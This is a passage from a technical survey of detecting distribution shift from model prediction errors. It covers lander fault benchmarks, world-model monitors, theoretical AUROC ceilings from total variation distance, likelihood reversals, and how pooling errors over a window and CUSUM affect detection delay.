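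Another version of the router learns a temperature, a single number that controls how randomly it chooses. The temperature alone was useless for detection, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.52. The entropy of the choices after applying the temperature had AUROCs of 0.83 for medicine and 0.82 for law, nearly as high as those of the predicted variance. A learned uncertainty parameter may contain very little information about distribution shift until the model combines it with the input.

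### Faults in a simulated lander

OOD-RL-Bench, by Mittag and colleagues, changes one thing at a time, unlike the text results, which compare whole data sets that differ in many ways. Its simulated lunar lander has a state of eight numbers, including position, speed, tilt and leg contact. The researchers fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs and tested them on 20 runs for each of nine faults. The AUROCs here come from their matched-time comparison, which removes the effect of scores that drift during every run.

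| Fault | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the sensors | Window statistics | 0.999 |
| Sensor readings shuffled in time | Window statistics | 0.999 |
| Sensor readings that drop to zero | Window statistics | 0.998 |
| Sudden jump to a different range of readings | State density | 0.997 |
| All movements larger than normal | Prediction error | 0.93 |
| Engine command gets stuck | State density | 0.92 |
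| Movements that grow gradually | Prediction error | 0.87 |
| Readings that arrive late | Prediction error | 0.70 |
| Larger movements only when the main engine fires | Prediction error | 0.64 |

The window statistics describe the last few states, for example by their mean, variance and slope. The density detector checks how common the current state was in normal runs. Neither uses forecasts, and both work very well when the readings themselves look strange. Prediction error is the best signal when each state looks plausible but doesn't follow from the previous state and action. Such cases are the second kind of shift from the first section, a change in P(Y|X), and they include the two hardest faults. Late readings are real states from up to ten steps earlier, so only their timing is wrong.

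The table slightly overstates performance because it uses the best of eight detectors for each fault, and an operator wouldn't know the fault in advance. Averaged over all nine faults, prediction error scored 0.874 and window statistics 0.839. The density detector, disagreement between several models, and the reconstruction error of a network that compresses and restores its input all scored between 0.70 and 0.73, and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.65.

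CUSUM came last, with an average of 0.495. It keeps a running sum of how far a statistic exceeds its normal mean, minus a small allowance, and resets the sum to zero whenever it becomes negative. It was not the best detector for any fault, although accumulating evidence should help it detect lasting changes such as the gradual growth in movements. This is probably partly because its scores also rose during normal runs, where the null AUROC was 0.64, so a fault added relatively little. CUSUM did work on at least one fault, for which it flagged 95% of the faulty steps and 13% of the normal ones. Its low average therefore reflects this choice of statistic and allowance more than a weakness of running sums in general.

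Mittag and colleagues also varied the size of a single fault, which gives the clearest evidence about distance. They multiplied every change in the lander's state by a constant and measured how well prediction error detected the fault.

| Movements multiplied by | AUROC | Normal steps flagged when the detector catches 95% of faulty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 0.61 | 70% |
| 1.30 | 0.71 | 56% |
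| 1.60 | 0.83 | 40% |
| 1.90 | 0.88 | 29% |
| 2.20 | 0.93 | 17% |

Every row uses the same detector, lander and kind of fault, so only the size of the change can explain the trend. The AUROC falls steadily toward chance as the change shrinks, with no sharp boundary between close and distant domains. Even a 30% increase in every movement is hard to recognize from single steps.

### Robots and planning

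Domberg and Schildbach's monitor tracks the average observation forecast error and the reward forecast error, and raises an alarm when either is more than three standard deviations from its rolling mean. They do not report an AUROC. By average observation error, the model car's move from simulation was a distant shift and the socks were a close one.

Two experiments in simulation show why the monitor also tracks the reward. The first halved the gear ratio of a random joint in a two-legged walker. The reward error rose quickly, but the observation error varied a lot between the ten runs because the walker sometimes continued almost normally and sometimes kept falling over. The second limited the motors in one hind leg of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to a third of their normal speed, and the monitor detected the change mainly from the drop in reward. Reward errors therefore help detect changes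 that affect the task, but a shift that leaves performance unaffected may go unnoticed. Without a false-alarm rate, this monitor is also hard to compare with the others.

*Behavioral Monitoring of JEPA World Models with Jacobian Centroids* (Walker, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2026) does report areas under the curve, but for a different question, whether various signals could predict which attempts at a task would fail. A JEPA world model, like the one Li and colleagues use, forecasts compressed images, here called embeddings. The tasks were Push-T, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block, and TwoRoom, which involves navigation. Walker and colleagues created the shift by placing goals 75 steps away instead of 25, which lowered the success rate from 88% to 19% in Push-T and from 84% to 35% in TwoRoom.

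| Signal | Push-T, near goals | Push-T, far goals | TwoRoom, near goals | TwoRoom, far goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Predicted and actual embeddings compared | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Distance between the plan's end and the goal | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Reconstruction error measures how poorly a set of 64 patterns from the training data reproduces the model's internal state. It indicates whether a state is unfamiliar, and it was the weakest signal in all four columns. The difference between the predicted and actual embeddings is much closer to a prediction error, and it worked considerably better in Push-T. The third signal is the distance between the goal and where the model predicts the plan will end. It doesn't use errors, and it was the best signal in three of the four columns.

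Prediction error seems to predict failure better in the Push-T results than in *stable-worldmodel*, where the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped. This may be because Walker and colleagues compare only the direction of the two embeddings, not the size of the error. Another possible reason is that their shift moves the goal without changing how the world behaves. The Push-T results measure how well each signal predicts failure within each set of goals, but not how well it separates near goals from far ones, which OOD detection would require.

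### Video, digits and simulated plasma

In *Single State Update Predictive Coding training for Time Series Forecasting*, Cardoni and Leroux (2026) tested predictive coding networks on videos of a handwritten digit that moves diagonally and bounces off the edges. The network predicts the next frame, and its mean squared error is the anomaly score. At frame 635 the digit reversed direction, reversed only its vertical motion, or changed into a different digit. They repeated each test 100 times.

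The changes are clear in the plots of the average error, but there is no AUROC, and two features of the test would complicate one. First, bounces also cause spikes, so large errors occur during normal motion. Second, the network keeps learning. With the new training method, the error soon returned to its usual level after a change, while with standard predictive coding it grew out of control. Cardoni and Leroux wanted this quick recovery, but for OOD detection it causes the problem from the second section, where an adaptive reference absorbs the shift. Here the whole model adapts, so freezing only the reference statistics would not help for long.

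Li, Tang and Bogacz (2025), in *Predictive Coding Model Detects Novelty on Different Levels of Representation Hierarchy*, trained a three-layer predictive coding network on 100 images of the digit 4. They then froze the network and added up the squared errors in each layer for the training images, new images of 4s, and images of 5s and 9s. The 9s look more like 4s than the 5s do, and they were harder to distinguish from 4s.

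The layers also differed in which differences they detected. In the lowest layer, which predicts pixels, the separation d between familiar and new 4s was about 2. If d is the usual difference between means in standard deviations, and both distributions are Gaussian with equal spread, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.92. In the top layer d was near 0, so that layer did not separate new 4s from familiar ones, but it still distinguished 4s from other digits. Summing the errors of all layers would mix these two kinds of novelty. Whether a new 4 should count as OOD depends on the monitor's purpose.

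In physical simulations, detection can depend on how far ahead the model forecasts. *Round-Trip Consistency* (2026) tests a model that can run a simulated flow of electrically conducting fluid both forward and backward. It detects unfamiliar flows by their cycle error, the mismatch after a forward and a backward pass, which can be calculated without new observations. The test compares a vortex the model had never seen with 50 familiar flows. The AUROC was 1.0 after 5 and 10 steps, then fell to between 0.64 and 0.88 at intermediate depths, where the errors on familiar flows had become almost as large. Because the test included only one unfamiliar flow, an AUROC of 1.0 means only that this flow ranked above the other 50, which would happen about 2% of the time with a random score.

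Detection is much harder on other scientific data. On *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the properties of materials, every detector without access to OOD examples had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance.

### Results by distance

The table orders the main results roughly from distant to close. Its last column shows what the word "distance" refers to in each case.

| Training domain and shifted domain | Signal | AUROC | Basis for the distance |
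|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile to Twitter (*AP-OOD*) | Perplexity | 0.99 | Perplexity itself |
| One programming language to another (*Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts*) | Sequence likelihood | 0.99 | Kind of change |
| Normal lander to movements × 2.2 (Mittag and colleagues) | Prediction error | 0.93 | Measured size of the change |
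| Science questions to medicine and law (Li and Wicker) | Predicted router variance | 0.83–0.84 | Authors' judgement |
| Normal lander to movements × 1.3 (Mittag and colleagues) | Prediction error | 0.71 | Measured size of the change |
| Code from one period to another (*Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts*) | Distance between representations | 0.68 | Kind of change |
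| Science questions to other science questions (Li and Wicker) | Predicted router variance | 0.61–0.71 | Authors' judgement |
| Normal lander to movements × 1.15 (Mittag and colleagues) | Prediction error | 0.61 | Measured size of the change |
| World model to its weakest shifts (Li and colleagues) | Squared error weighted by inverse covariance | 0.44–0.60 | Measured strength of the shift |
| The Pile to company reports (*AP-OOD*) | Perplexity | 0.48 | Perplexity itself |

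Li and Wicker chose their close and distant domains by subject matter before testing them. This avoids circularity, but AUROC still differed by 0.10 between the two parts of ARC, which both count as close. A person's judgment of similarity can also differ from similarity measured with the model. By Mahalanobis distance, 4chan posts looked more typical of the Pile than annual reports did, which few readers would guess.

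The size of a change can be used to compare faults fairly only if they are of the same kind. For example, one fault enlarges the lander's movements on every step, and another does so only when the main engine fires. The second is much harder to detect, even though it alters the movements in the same way. Domberg and Schildbach suggest measuring distance by how long the model takes to adapt. Their car needed about 40,000 steps after the move from simulation and 10,000 after they added the socks. This measure fits their results, but an operator could calculate it only after retraining the model.

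Li and colleagues come closest to providing a common scale. They calculate the noncentrality, which is the size of a shift's effect on the errors relative to the normal noise. They used it to predict their detector's AUROC for 254 shifts of different kinds and strengths, and with windows of 20 the predictions were within 0.05 of the measured values.

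## Why close domains escape detection

The low AUROCs in close domains have two causes. Sometimes the errors have almost the same distribution in both domains, so no score can separate the domains well. In other cases the errors differ clearly, but the score doesn't reflect the difference or ranks the domains in the wrong order, so a better score would help.

### Overlapping error distributions

In the running example's close domain, Q has an AUROC of only 0.58 for one step. Changing the formula for the score can't improve the AUROC by much, because the close domain and the training domain mostly produce the same errors.

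The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart two distributions are as the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same values. It also equals one minus the overlap, which is the area that lies under both density curves (*Guaranteed Deterministic Bounds on the Total Variation Distance between Univariate Mixtures*, 2018).

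Any detector with a threshold flags some set of error vectors. The detection rate is the probability of that set in the shifted domain, and the false-alarm rate is its probability in the training domain. These two probabilities can differ by at most the TV, so

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + TV

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, use this inequality to ask how well any detector could recognize text written by a language model. It leads to a ceiling on the AUROC, which they credit to earlier work by Sadasivan and colleagues. Let x be the false-alarm rate. While x is below 1 − TV, the detection rate can be at most x + TV, and the area under this part of the curve is (1 − TV)²/2 + TV(1 − TV). Beyond that point the detection rate can be at most 1, which adds an area of TV. The total is

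AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If the TV is 0.1, for example, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595.

The TV between two distributions of 64 errors can be hard to calculate, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence K limits it. Pinsker's inequality, which *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) uses to limit ROC curves in a similar way, is

TV ≤ √(K/2)

In the close domain, K is about 0.0006 per dimension. The divergences of independent dimensions add, so the total is 0.039 and the TV is at most 0.139. The AUROC for one step is therefore at most 0.5 + 0.139 − 0.010, or about 0.63.

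The exact TV can also be calculated here from the chi-square distribution of Q alone, because all 64 variances change by the same factor.

| Domain | Exact TV | Ceiling from Pinsker's inequality | Ceiling from the exact TV | Best possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant (r = 1.5) | 0.75 | None | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Close (r = 1.05) | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Close and simpler (r = 0.95) | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

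In the distant domain, Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 1.23 on the total variation distance, which is uninformative because that distance can't exceed 1. The inequality is most useful for small shifts.

The likelihood ratio, which is the density of the errors in the shifted domain divided by their density in the training domain, gives the best possible AUROC. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) explain in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that ranking by this ratio gives the highest detection rate at every false-alarm rate. If all the variances grow by the same factor, the ratio rises with Q. Q is therefore the best score for the close domain, and 0.58 is the highest AUROC possible from a single step.

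Chakraborty and colleagues call their bound tight because the likelihood ratio attains it. It does so at one threshold, where the ratio equals 1. To reach the AUROC ceiling, a detector would have to attain the bound at every threshold, which is possible only if each error vector either is equally likely in both domains or occurs in just one. Gaussian errors don't meet this condition, so the last column stays below the ceiling.

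### Models that generalize

The error distributions can overlap because the model predicts the new domain as well as the old one. *MOOD*, the materials benchmark on which every detector had a median AUROC near chance, gives an idea of how often this happens. *MOOD* trained four kinds of neural network to predict five properties of crystals, including refractive index and stiffness. For each shift, it split the materials by a simple rule, such as whether they contain nitrogen or have a cubic structure, then trained on the larger group and treated the smaller one as OOD. Dropping groups with too few materials left 264 combinations of property, network and shift.

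The network's average error was higher on the OOD materials than on the familiar ones in only 153 of the 264 settings. In the other 111, it predicted the supposedly OOD materials at least as well.

The network ALIGNN predicted the logarithm of the bulk modulus, which measures resistance to compression. Averaged over all the shifts, its error was 0.060 on familiar materials and 0.061 on OOD materials. If the errors were Gaussian with a mean of 0, the variance ratio would be 1.03, and ranking materials by the size of their error would give an AUROC of 0.51. For the shear modulus, which measures resistance to twisting and sliding, a shift based on halogen content raised the same network's error from 0.071 to 0.266. The AUROC would then be 0.83 under the same assumption.

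The 15 detectors in *MOOD* score the network's internal representation of a material rather than its prediction error, which can't be calculated for a new material until someone measures or simulates its true properties. They still worked better when the errors grew. The best detector compares the direction of a material's representation with that of the most similar training material. Across the 153 settings where the error was higher, each doubling of the error went with an increase of about 0.18 in this detector's AUROC. The size of the increase in error explained 45% of the variation in AUROC. But the detector's average AUROC in these settings was only 0.549, partly because many of the increases in error were tiny.

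*MOOD* offers a physical explanation for the networks' success. The bulk modulus depends mainly on density and average bond stiffness. A network can predict it from these coarse quantities and discard most details of composition and symmetry, so changing those details affects neither the error nor the representation.

A monitor that misses such a shift may still be adequate for an operator who only wants a warning when predictions become unreliable, but not for one who needs to know that the data come from a new source. Even a small prediction error doesn't guarantee good performance, as the example of the socks on the model car showed.

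Some of the near-chance results may also be due to how OOD was defined. *MOOD* points out that highly symmetric crystals lie near the center of the training data. In some settings, the "OOD" group's average composition was closer to the training average than that of a random sample of familiar materials.

### Changes in correlation

A shift can greatly change the joint distribution of the errors while leaving the distribution in each dimension the same. Suppose two errors each have the same distribution in both domains, with mean 0 and variance 1, but are independent in the training domain and have a correlation of 0.9 in the shifted domain. A monitor that tracks each dimension's precision separately cannot detect this shift, however accurate its estimates are.

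The sum of squares, Q, averages 2 in both domains, but its distribution changes. When the errors move together, they are more often both small and occasionally both large. A shifted step therefore usually has a slightly lower Q than a training step, and Q's AUROC is 0.44. The Mahalanobis distance doesn't help because it equals Q when the training errors are uncorrelated.

Yet the two distributions are far apart. Their divergence is

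K = −½ ln(1 − 0.9²) = 0.83

This is more than 20 times the total divergence of the close domain across all 64 dimensions. A score that accounts for the relation between the two errors can use this difference.

| Score for one step | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Q, or the Mahalanobis distance with the training covariance | 0.44 |
| Product of the two errors | 0.74 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.83 |

The product of the errors works because it is positive whenever they have the same sign. The likelihood ratio works better, but an operator could calculate it only if they already knew the new correlation.

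The contrast grows with more dimensions. If the 64 errors form 32 such pairs, Q has an AUROC of 0.49, while the sum of the 32 products has an AUROC above 0.99. Averaging Q over a longer window would only bring its AUROC closer to 0.5, because its mean doesn't change.

*The Quality of the Covariance Selection Through Detection Problem and AUC Bounds* (Tafaghodi Khajavi and Kuh, 2016) analyzes in general how easily a detector could distinguish a Gaussian distribution from a simplified version that keeps every variance but only some of the correlations. The best possible AUROC depends only on the eigenvalues of one matrix, the original covariance matrix multiplied by the inverse of the simplified one. If the two distributions are identical, all the eigenvalues are 1. For the pair of errors above, they are 0.53 and 10. In the paper's simulations, the gap between the best AUROC and 1 shrank exponentially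 as the number of variables grew.

Frozen training statistics detect a lost correlation much better than a new one. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9 in the training domain and none in the shifted one, the average squared Mahalanobis distance rises from 2 to 10.5, and the distance has an AUROC of 0.76. To find new correlations, a monitor has to estimate the current covariance from a window, and that estimate is noisy in high dimensions.

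It isn't clear how often this problem occurs in practice. In the crane tests by Beddow and colleagues, including the correlations in the distance made almost no difference. But the faults in those tests also changed individual dimensions, so the tests didn't isolate a shift in correlation.

### Domains that are easier to predict

If the shifted domain is easier to predict, its errors shrink and the ranking reverses, as in the "close and simpler" domain. Reversed rankings became widely known through research on images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained models to estimate the probability density of an image, and expected unfamiliar images to get a low density. They trained one model, Glow, on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

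For a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, average surprise was lower on the house numbers in SVHN (2.39 bits per dimension) than on CIFAR-10 test images (3.46). Similarly, a model trained on pictures of clothing had an average surprise of 1.83 on handwritten digits and 2.96 on clothing. Two other types of model showed the same reversal, and averaging five copies of Glow hardly changed the result.

To explain this, Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the log-likelihood by a quadratic function around the mean of the data. If both domains have the same mean, the first-order terms cancel and

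average log-likelihood in the shifted domain − average in the training domain ≈ ½ Tr[H(Σ_shifted − Σ_training)]

Here H contains the second derivatives of the model's log-likelihood at the mean, Σ_shifted and Σ_training are the covariance matrices of the data, and Tr adds up the diagonal elements. If the log-likelihood has a single peak and curves downward in every direction, a lower variance gives a higher average likelihood. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar means, but SVHN varies less in all three color channels, with variances of 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. To check this, they lowered the variance of images by making them grayer, and the likelihood rose. As the formula also implies, a model trained on SVHN didn't give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood than SVHN.

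They call the approximation crude and work out the image case only for a simplified version of Glow. For Gaussian prediction errors with frozen reference statistics, however, the formula is exact because the log-likelihood is quadratic. If all 64 variances fall by 5%, the average surprise falls by 64 × 0.05 / 2 = 1.6.

A better model would not necessarily solve the problem. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (2019) notes that, by this analysis, OOD data can have the higher likelihood even if the model matches the training distribution perfectly. The same thing happens in the running example, where the ranking reverses even though the reference statistics are exact.

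The likelihood ratio rises with Q when the error variance grows and falls with Q when the variance shrinks, so the best ranking for one domain is the worst for the other. A detector can't determine from training data alone which domain it will encounter. Järve and colleagues prove that ranking by low training density is optimal if OOD data are spread uniformly over the input space. But data from a simpler domain are far from uniform, because they concentrate where the training density is highest.

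The reversal also shows that the most likely values need not be typical. In the training domain of the running example, the single most likely error vector consists of 64 zeros and has a Q of 0, but actual steps have a Q near 64. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore tests whether the likelihood is close to its usual value, instead of whether it is high. This detected several of the image data sets that the original ranking had missed. The test is two-sided, so it works well when the gap is large, as it was for the house numbers, but barely helps with a single step from the running example's simpler domain.

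A reversal doesn't require the shifted data to lie closer to the training average. The mean squared distance from a reference point has two parts:

mean squared distance = squared distance of the group's center + spread around that center

Prediction errors can become more biased while their variance shrinks at least enough to offset the effect on Q. If every variance in the running example fell by 5% and every error also gained a bias of 0.22 standard deviations, the average of Q would stay at about 64.

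*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) reports this pattern inside language models. The detector summarizes how a text's internal representation changes from layer to layer in nine numbers, then calculates their Mahalanobis distance from the average for normal texts. A larger distance is supposed to mean a more unusual text. Saghir compared only texts of similar length, because length had a large effect on some scores. For one alternative score, matching the lengths reduced the AUROC for spam messages from 0.919 to 0.530.

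The OOD texts in the table below are toxic conversations (ToxicChat), hateful tweets (HateSpeech), toxic online comments (Civil Comments) and spam. The second and third columns give the difference between the OOD and normal texts in each part of the mean squared distance. For the last column, Saghir moved the OOD points toward or away from their own center until their spread matched that of the normal texts.

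| OOD texts | Center | Spread | AUROC | AUROC with equal spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | +0.7 | −2.4 | 0.457 | 0.572 |
| HateSpeech | +0.4 | −2.1 | 0.444 | 0.545 |
| Civil Comments | +0.2 | −0.5 | 0.467 | 0.488 |
| Spam | +5.1 | +4.3 | 0.742 | 0.636 |

In all four cases, the center of the OOD texts is farther from the reference than the center of the normal texts. But the toxic and hateful texts are more alike than the normal texts, so their distances from the reference tend to be smaller overall. Equalizing the spread raised the AUROC for ToxicChat and HateSpeech, although the result for HateSpeech was still not clearly above chance. It hurt detection of spam, whose wide spread had helped distinguish it from normal text. For Civil Comments, the change in AUROC was too small to distinguish from sampling error. Equalizing made the mean squared distance of the toxic comments larger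 than that of the normal ones, but AUROC depends on comparisons between individual texts, and in most of these the toxic comment was still closer to the reference.

The adjustment is useful only as an experiment because it requires labels for the OOD texts. The reversal appeared in a new test with ironic tweets, where the AUROC was 0.435, but it did not clearly appear in any of ten other data sets. Five of those gave results above chance and five were inconclusive. On new examples from ToxicChat, the AUROC's uncertainty range also included 0.5. Saghir's detector uses internal representations rather than prediction errors, but the arithmetic of center and spread applies to both.

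### Models that respond too weakly

Some detectors evaluate a forecast before its error is observable. For example, a robot may need to detect an unfamiliar action before taking it, so it checks whether the predicted next state resembles the states in the training data. This check fails if the model underestimates the action's effect, because a wrong forecast can then look normal.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* with a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and steers around an obstacle. They trained a world model only on drives without collisions. These drives included many positions near the obstacle but few different steering commands there, since most other commands would have caused a crash. The model therefore learned little about what steering does near the obstacle and predicted similar next states for very different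 commands. As the researchers moved the commands further from those in the training data, the average score of a detector based on the nearest training examples stayed below its alarm threshold.

They also prove a condition under which this failure must occur. Start with a familiar command that the detector accepts, and consider another command at a distance d from it. The condition uses six quantities:

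- m: the true next state moves by at least m × d.
- L: the predicted next state moves by at most L × d, where L is smaller than m.
- ε₀: the prediction error for the familiar command.
- γ: the amount by which the familiar command's score lies below the alarm threshold.
- K: the most that the score can change per unit of change in the predicted state (not the divergence).
- E: the prediction error that the operator considers too large.

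The true and predicted states move apart as d grows, so the prediction error is at least (m − L)d − ε₀. Meanwhile the score rises by at most K × L × d. The detector therefore accepts the command even though its prediction error exceeds E whenever

(E + ε₀) / (m − L) < d ≤ γ / (K × L)

The result also requires d to be small enough for the assumptions about m and L to hold.

Suppose m = 2, L = 0.2, ε₀ = 0.1, γ = 0.3, K = 1 and E = 0.8. The left side is 0.9/1.8 = 0.5 and the right side is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. Every command at a distance between 0.5 and 1.5 then passes the check, although its prediction error is above 0.8. At a distance of 1.5, the error is at least 2.6. If the model responded more strongly, with L = 1, the left side would be 0.9 and the right side 0.3, so no command would meet the condition. The detector could still fail in that case, because the condition is sufficient for failure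 but not necessary.

Accuracy on familiar commands does not prevent failure, and a smaller ε₀ widens the range of commands for which the condition guarantees it. Comparing several models may not help, because models trained on the same limited data can share the same weak response and make the same wrong forecast. In some of Yu and colleagues' examples, the disagreement between models fell as the command became less familiar.

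To test whether the weak response was responsible, they added a training penalty for ignoring commands in well-covered regions. They then used the same kinds of detector to block unfamiliar commands from a random driver. In simulation, the share of safe drives rose from 60% to 80% with the nearest-neighbor detector, from 91% to 96% with a detector based on estimated density, and from 38% to 44% with model disagreement. On a real robot, with only 50 trials per detector, the shares rose from 24% to 38%, from 90% to 100% and from 15% to 75%, respectively. These figures measure safety, not AUROC, but they support the explanation because the main change was in how the model responds to commands.

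A monitor that waits for the next observation is much less affected by this problem. The true errors in these cases are large, so the prediction error would reveal the unfamiliar command one step later, though that may be too late for a vehicle near an obstacle.

### Limits of the score and limits of the data

The AUROC ceiling depends on which distributions the TV is calculated between. The TV can only stay the same or shrink when errors are calculated from the full data, and again when a score is calculated from the errors. An AUROC near 0.5 for Q therefore doesn't show that the domains are indistinguishable. Suppose a robot moves from a gray floor to a red one that is otherwise identical, and its errors in predicting movement don't change. The TV between the error distributions is 0, so every score based only on those errors has an AUROC of 0.5, even though a single camera pixel might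 separate the two floors perfectly.

In the running example's close domain, Q is already the best score for a single step, so the errors themselves limit detection. In the correlation example, Q has an AUROC of 0.44, but a better score could reach 0.83 using the same two errors. We can't tell from Q alone whether the errors or the score limits detection.

*MOOD* trains supervised probes, which are simple classifiers, on labeled in-distribution and OOD examples. The probes show whether the representation contains a difference that a classifier can find, but they aren't usable as detectors because they need labeled OOD data. For two of the five properties, the refractive index and the shear modulus, the linear probe had an average AUROC of 0.60, though it scored almost 1.0 in some settings. Where the probe did well, the best label-free detector often stayed near 0.5 or 0.6, so the detectors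 missed information that was present in the representation.

For the other three properties, the probe averaged between 0.49 and 0.50. A more flexible probe did no better, so a more complex boundary between the groups probably doesn't explain the failure. The two groups often differed in chemical composition, and the probe stayed near chance even when they differed substantially. The networks had apparently discarded this difference while learning to predict the property. A better score computed from the same representation is unlikely to help with these properties, but a detector that uses the composition directly might.

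A failed probe shows only that these two types of classifier found nothing. A successful probe may overstate what a detector could do on a new shift, because fitting to OOD examples can train the probe to recognize one particular data set, as Lee and Kang found. For the refractive index and the shear modulus, the average gap between the probe and the best label-free detector was small, at 0.03 and 0.04. The strongest evidence of missed information comes from individual settings.

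The same check would work for an error monitor if some data from the shifted domain were available. A classifier trained on the error vectors could show whether they contain a difference between the domains that Q misses. If that classifier couldn't separate the domains, a second one trained on the inputs could show whether the difference is present there. Judging by how different the inputs look is a poor substitute for this test. In *MOOD*, seven of the eight settings with a probe AUROC above 0.97 were shifts in oxygen or halogen content between groups with fairly similar average compositions.

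## What longer observation and other signals add

In the close domain of the running example, no score based on a single step's errors can have an AUROC above 0.58. But a monitor usually has data from many steps, and may also have access to the inputs or the model's internal representations.

### Pooling errors over a window

The simplest way to use more steps is to average Q over a window of n of them. If the steps are independent, the mean of this average stays the same while its standard deviation shrinks by a factor of √n. Q averages 67.2 in the close domain and 64 in the training domain. The difference of 3.2 is small compared with the standard deviation of a single step, 11.3, but large compared with that of a 100-step average, 1.13. In the running example, the AUROC is approximately

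AUROC ≈ Φ(4√n · ln r)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. For r = 1.05, this gives 0.58 for one step, 0.73 for ten and 0.97 for 100.

In the simpler domain, where r is 0.95, pooling more steps makes the wrong ranking more consistent, and Q's AUROC falls from 0.42 for one step to 0.02 for 100. A two-sided test still benefits from pooling, because the 100-step average is 2.8 standard deviations below normal.

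Correlated errors reduce the gain from longer observation. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation decays geometrically with the number of steps between errors, 100 steps contain about as much information about the variance as 22 independent ones, and the close domain's AUROC falls from 0.97 to 0.82.

*Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (2026) uses this kind of pooling for a model that learns to act from recorded trajectories. The method averages the squared error of the next-state forecast over a rolling window, because a persistent rise matters more than a single spike, and sets the alarm threshold using held-out recordings. The paper treats this threshold as a practical guide without a guaranteed false-alarm rate, since the model's actions can lead to a different mix of states from the one in the recordings.

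Pooling has a limit that independent steps conceal. Suppose the 64 errors come from a model that reads documents, and the error variance also differs between documents from the same domain, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A longer window then measures each document's own variance more accurately. But a variance of 1.05 could belong to a typical document from the close domain or to a slightly difficult one from the training domain. However long the window, the AUROC can't rise above about

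Φ(0.05 / (0.10 × √2)) = 0.64

| Steps from one document | AUROC if all documents are alike | AUROC if documents differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The same differences between documents hardly affect detection in the distant domain, where the AUROC for long documents stays above 0.99. Detection depends on the size of the shift relative to the normal variation between documents.

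Averaging over several documents also reduces that variation. With about 30 long documents from the same source, the close domain's AUROC returns to 0.97. This helps an operator who wants to know whether a whole source has changed, but not one who has to judge a single document. Averaging also requires the documents to come from the same domain. If only one in ten comes from the close domain, the average error variance rises by 0.5%.

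### CUSUM and the delay before an alarm

A fixed window requires a compromise, because a short one misses small shifts and a long one reacts slowly to large ones. CUSUM's running sum has no fixed window. In its standard form, each step adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. For a change in variance by a factor of r, the calculation is

ℓₜ = ½ [(1 − 1/r) Qₜ − 64 ln r]

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ)

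In the training domain ℓ is negative on average, so W keeps returning to zero. After the shift, ℓ averages K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence per step, and W climbs at that rate. An alarm threshold of ln γ keeps the mean time to a false alarm at γ steps or more. The time W needs to climb from zero to the threshold is therefore roughly

delay ≈ ln γ / K

For γ = 10,000, ln γ is 9.2, which gives these delays:

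| Variance ratio r | Divergence per step | Approximate delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 1.05 | 0.039 | 240 |
| 0.95 | 0.041 | 220 |
| 1.01 | 0.0016 | 5,800 |
| 1 | 0 | Unbounded |

For small shifts, K is proportional to (r − 1)², so halving the shift makes the delay about four times as long. At r = 1.01, the formula is only a rough guide because false alarms are almost as frequent as detections. If the error distributions are identical, the sum does not tend to rise, and every alarm is due to chance.

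Reducing false alarms adds comparatively little delay, because the delay depends on the logarithm of γ. With γ = 10,000, a monitor that checks 20 steps per second would raise a false alarm about every eight minutes. Reducing false alarms to one a day would increase the close domain's delay from 240 steps to about 370, or from 12 seconds to 19.

The formula for ℓ contains r, which an operator rarely knows in advance. A CUSUM designed for r = 1.5 is nearly useless in the close domain, because ℓ is negative on average unless the true ratio exceeds about 1.22. One designed for r = 1.05 still detects the distant domain, but takes about 13 steps instead of three, so it is safer to design for the smallest shift that matters. Neither detects a fall in variance, which requires a second sum with r below 1.

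Normal variation can also cause false alarms here. In the example with documents, a training-domain document with an error variance of 1.10 is only one standard deviation above average, but a CUSUM designed for r = 1.05 would raise an alarm after about 80 steps.

### Two kinds of normal driving

*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) addresses this problem in self-driving cars with DC-MMD, a detector that monitors a model forecasting the paths of nearby vehicles. The model's error at each step is a single number, the average distance in meters between the forecast and actual positions, so DC-MMD has no separate dimensions to track.

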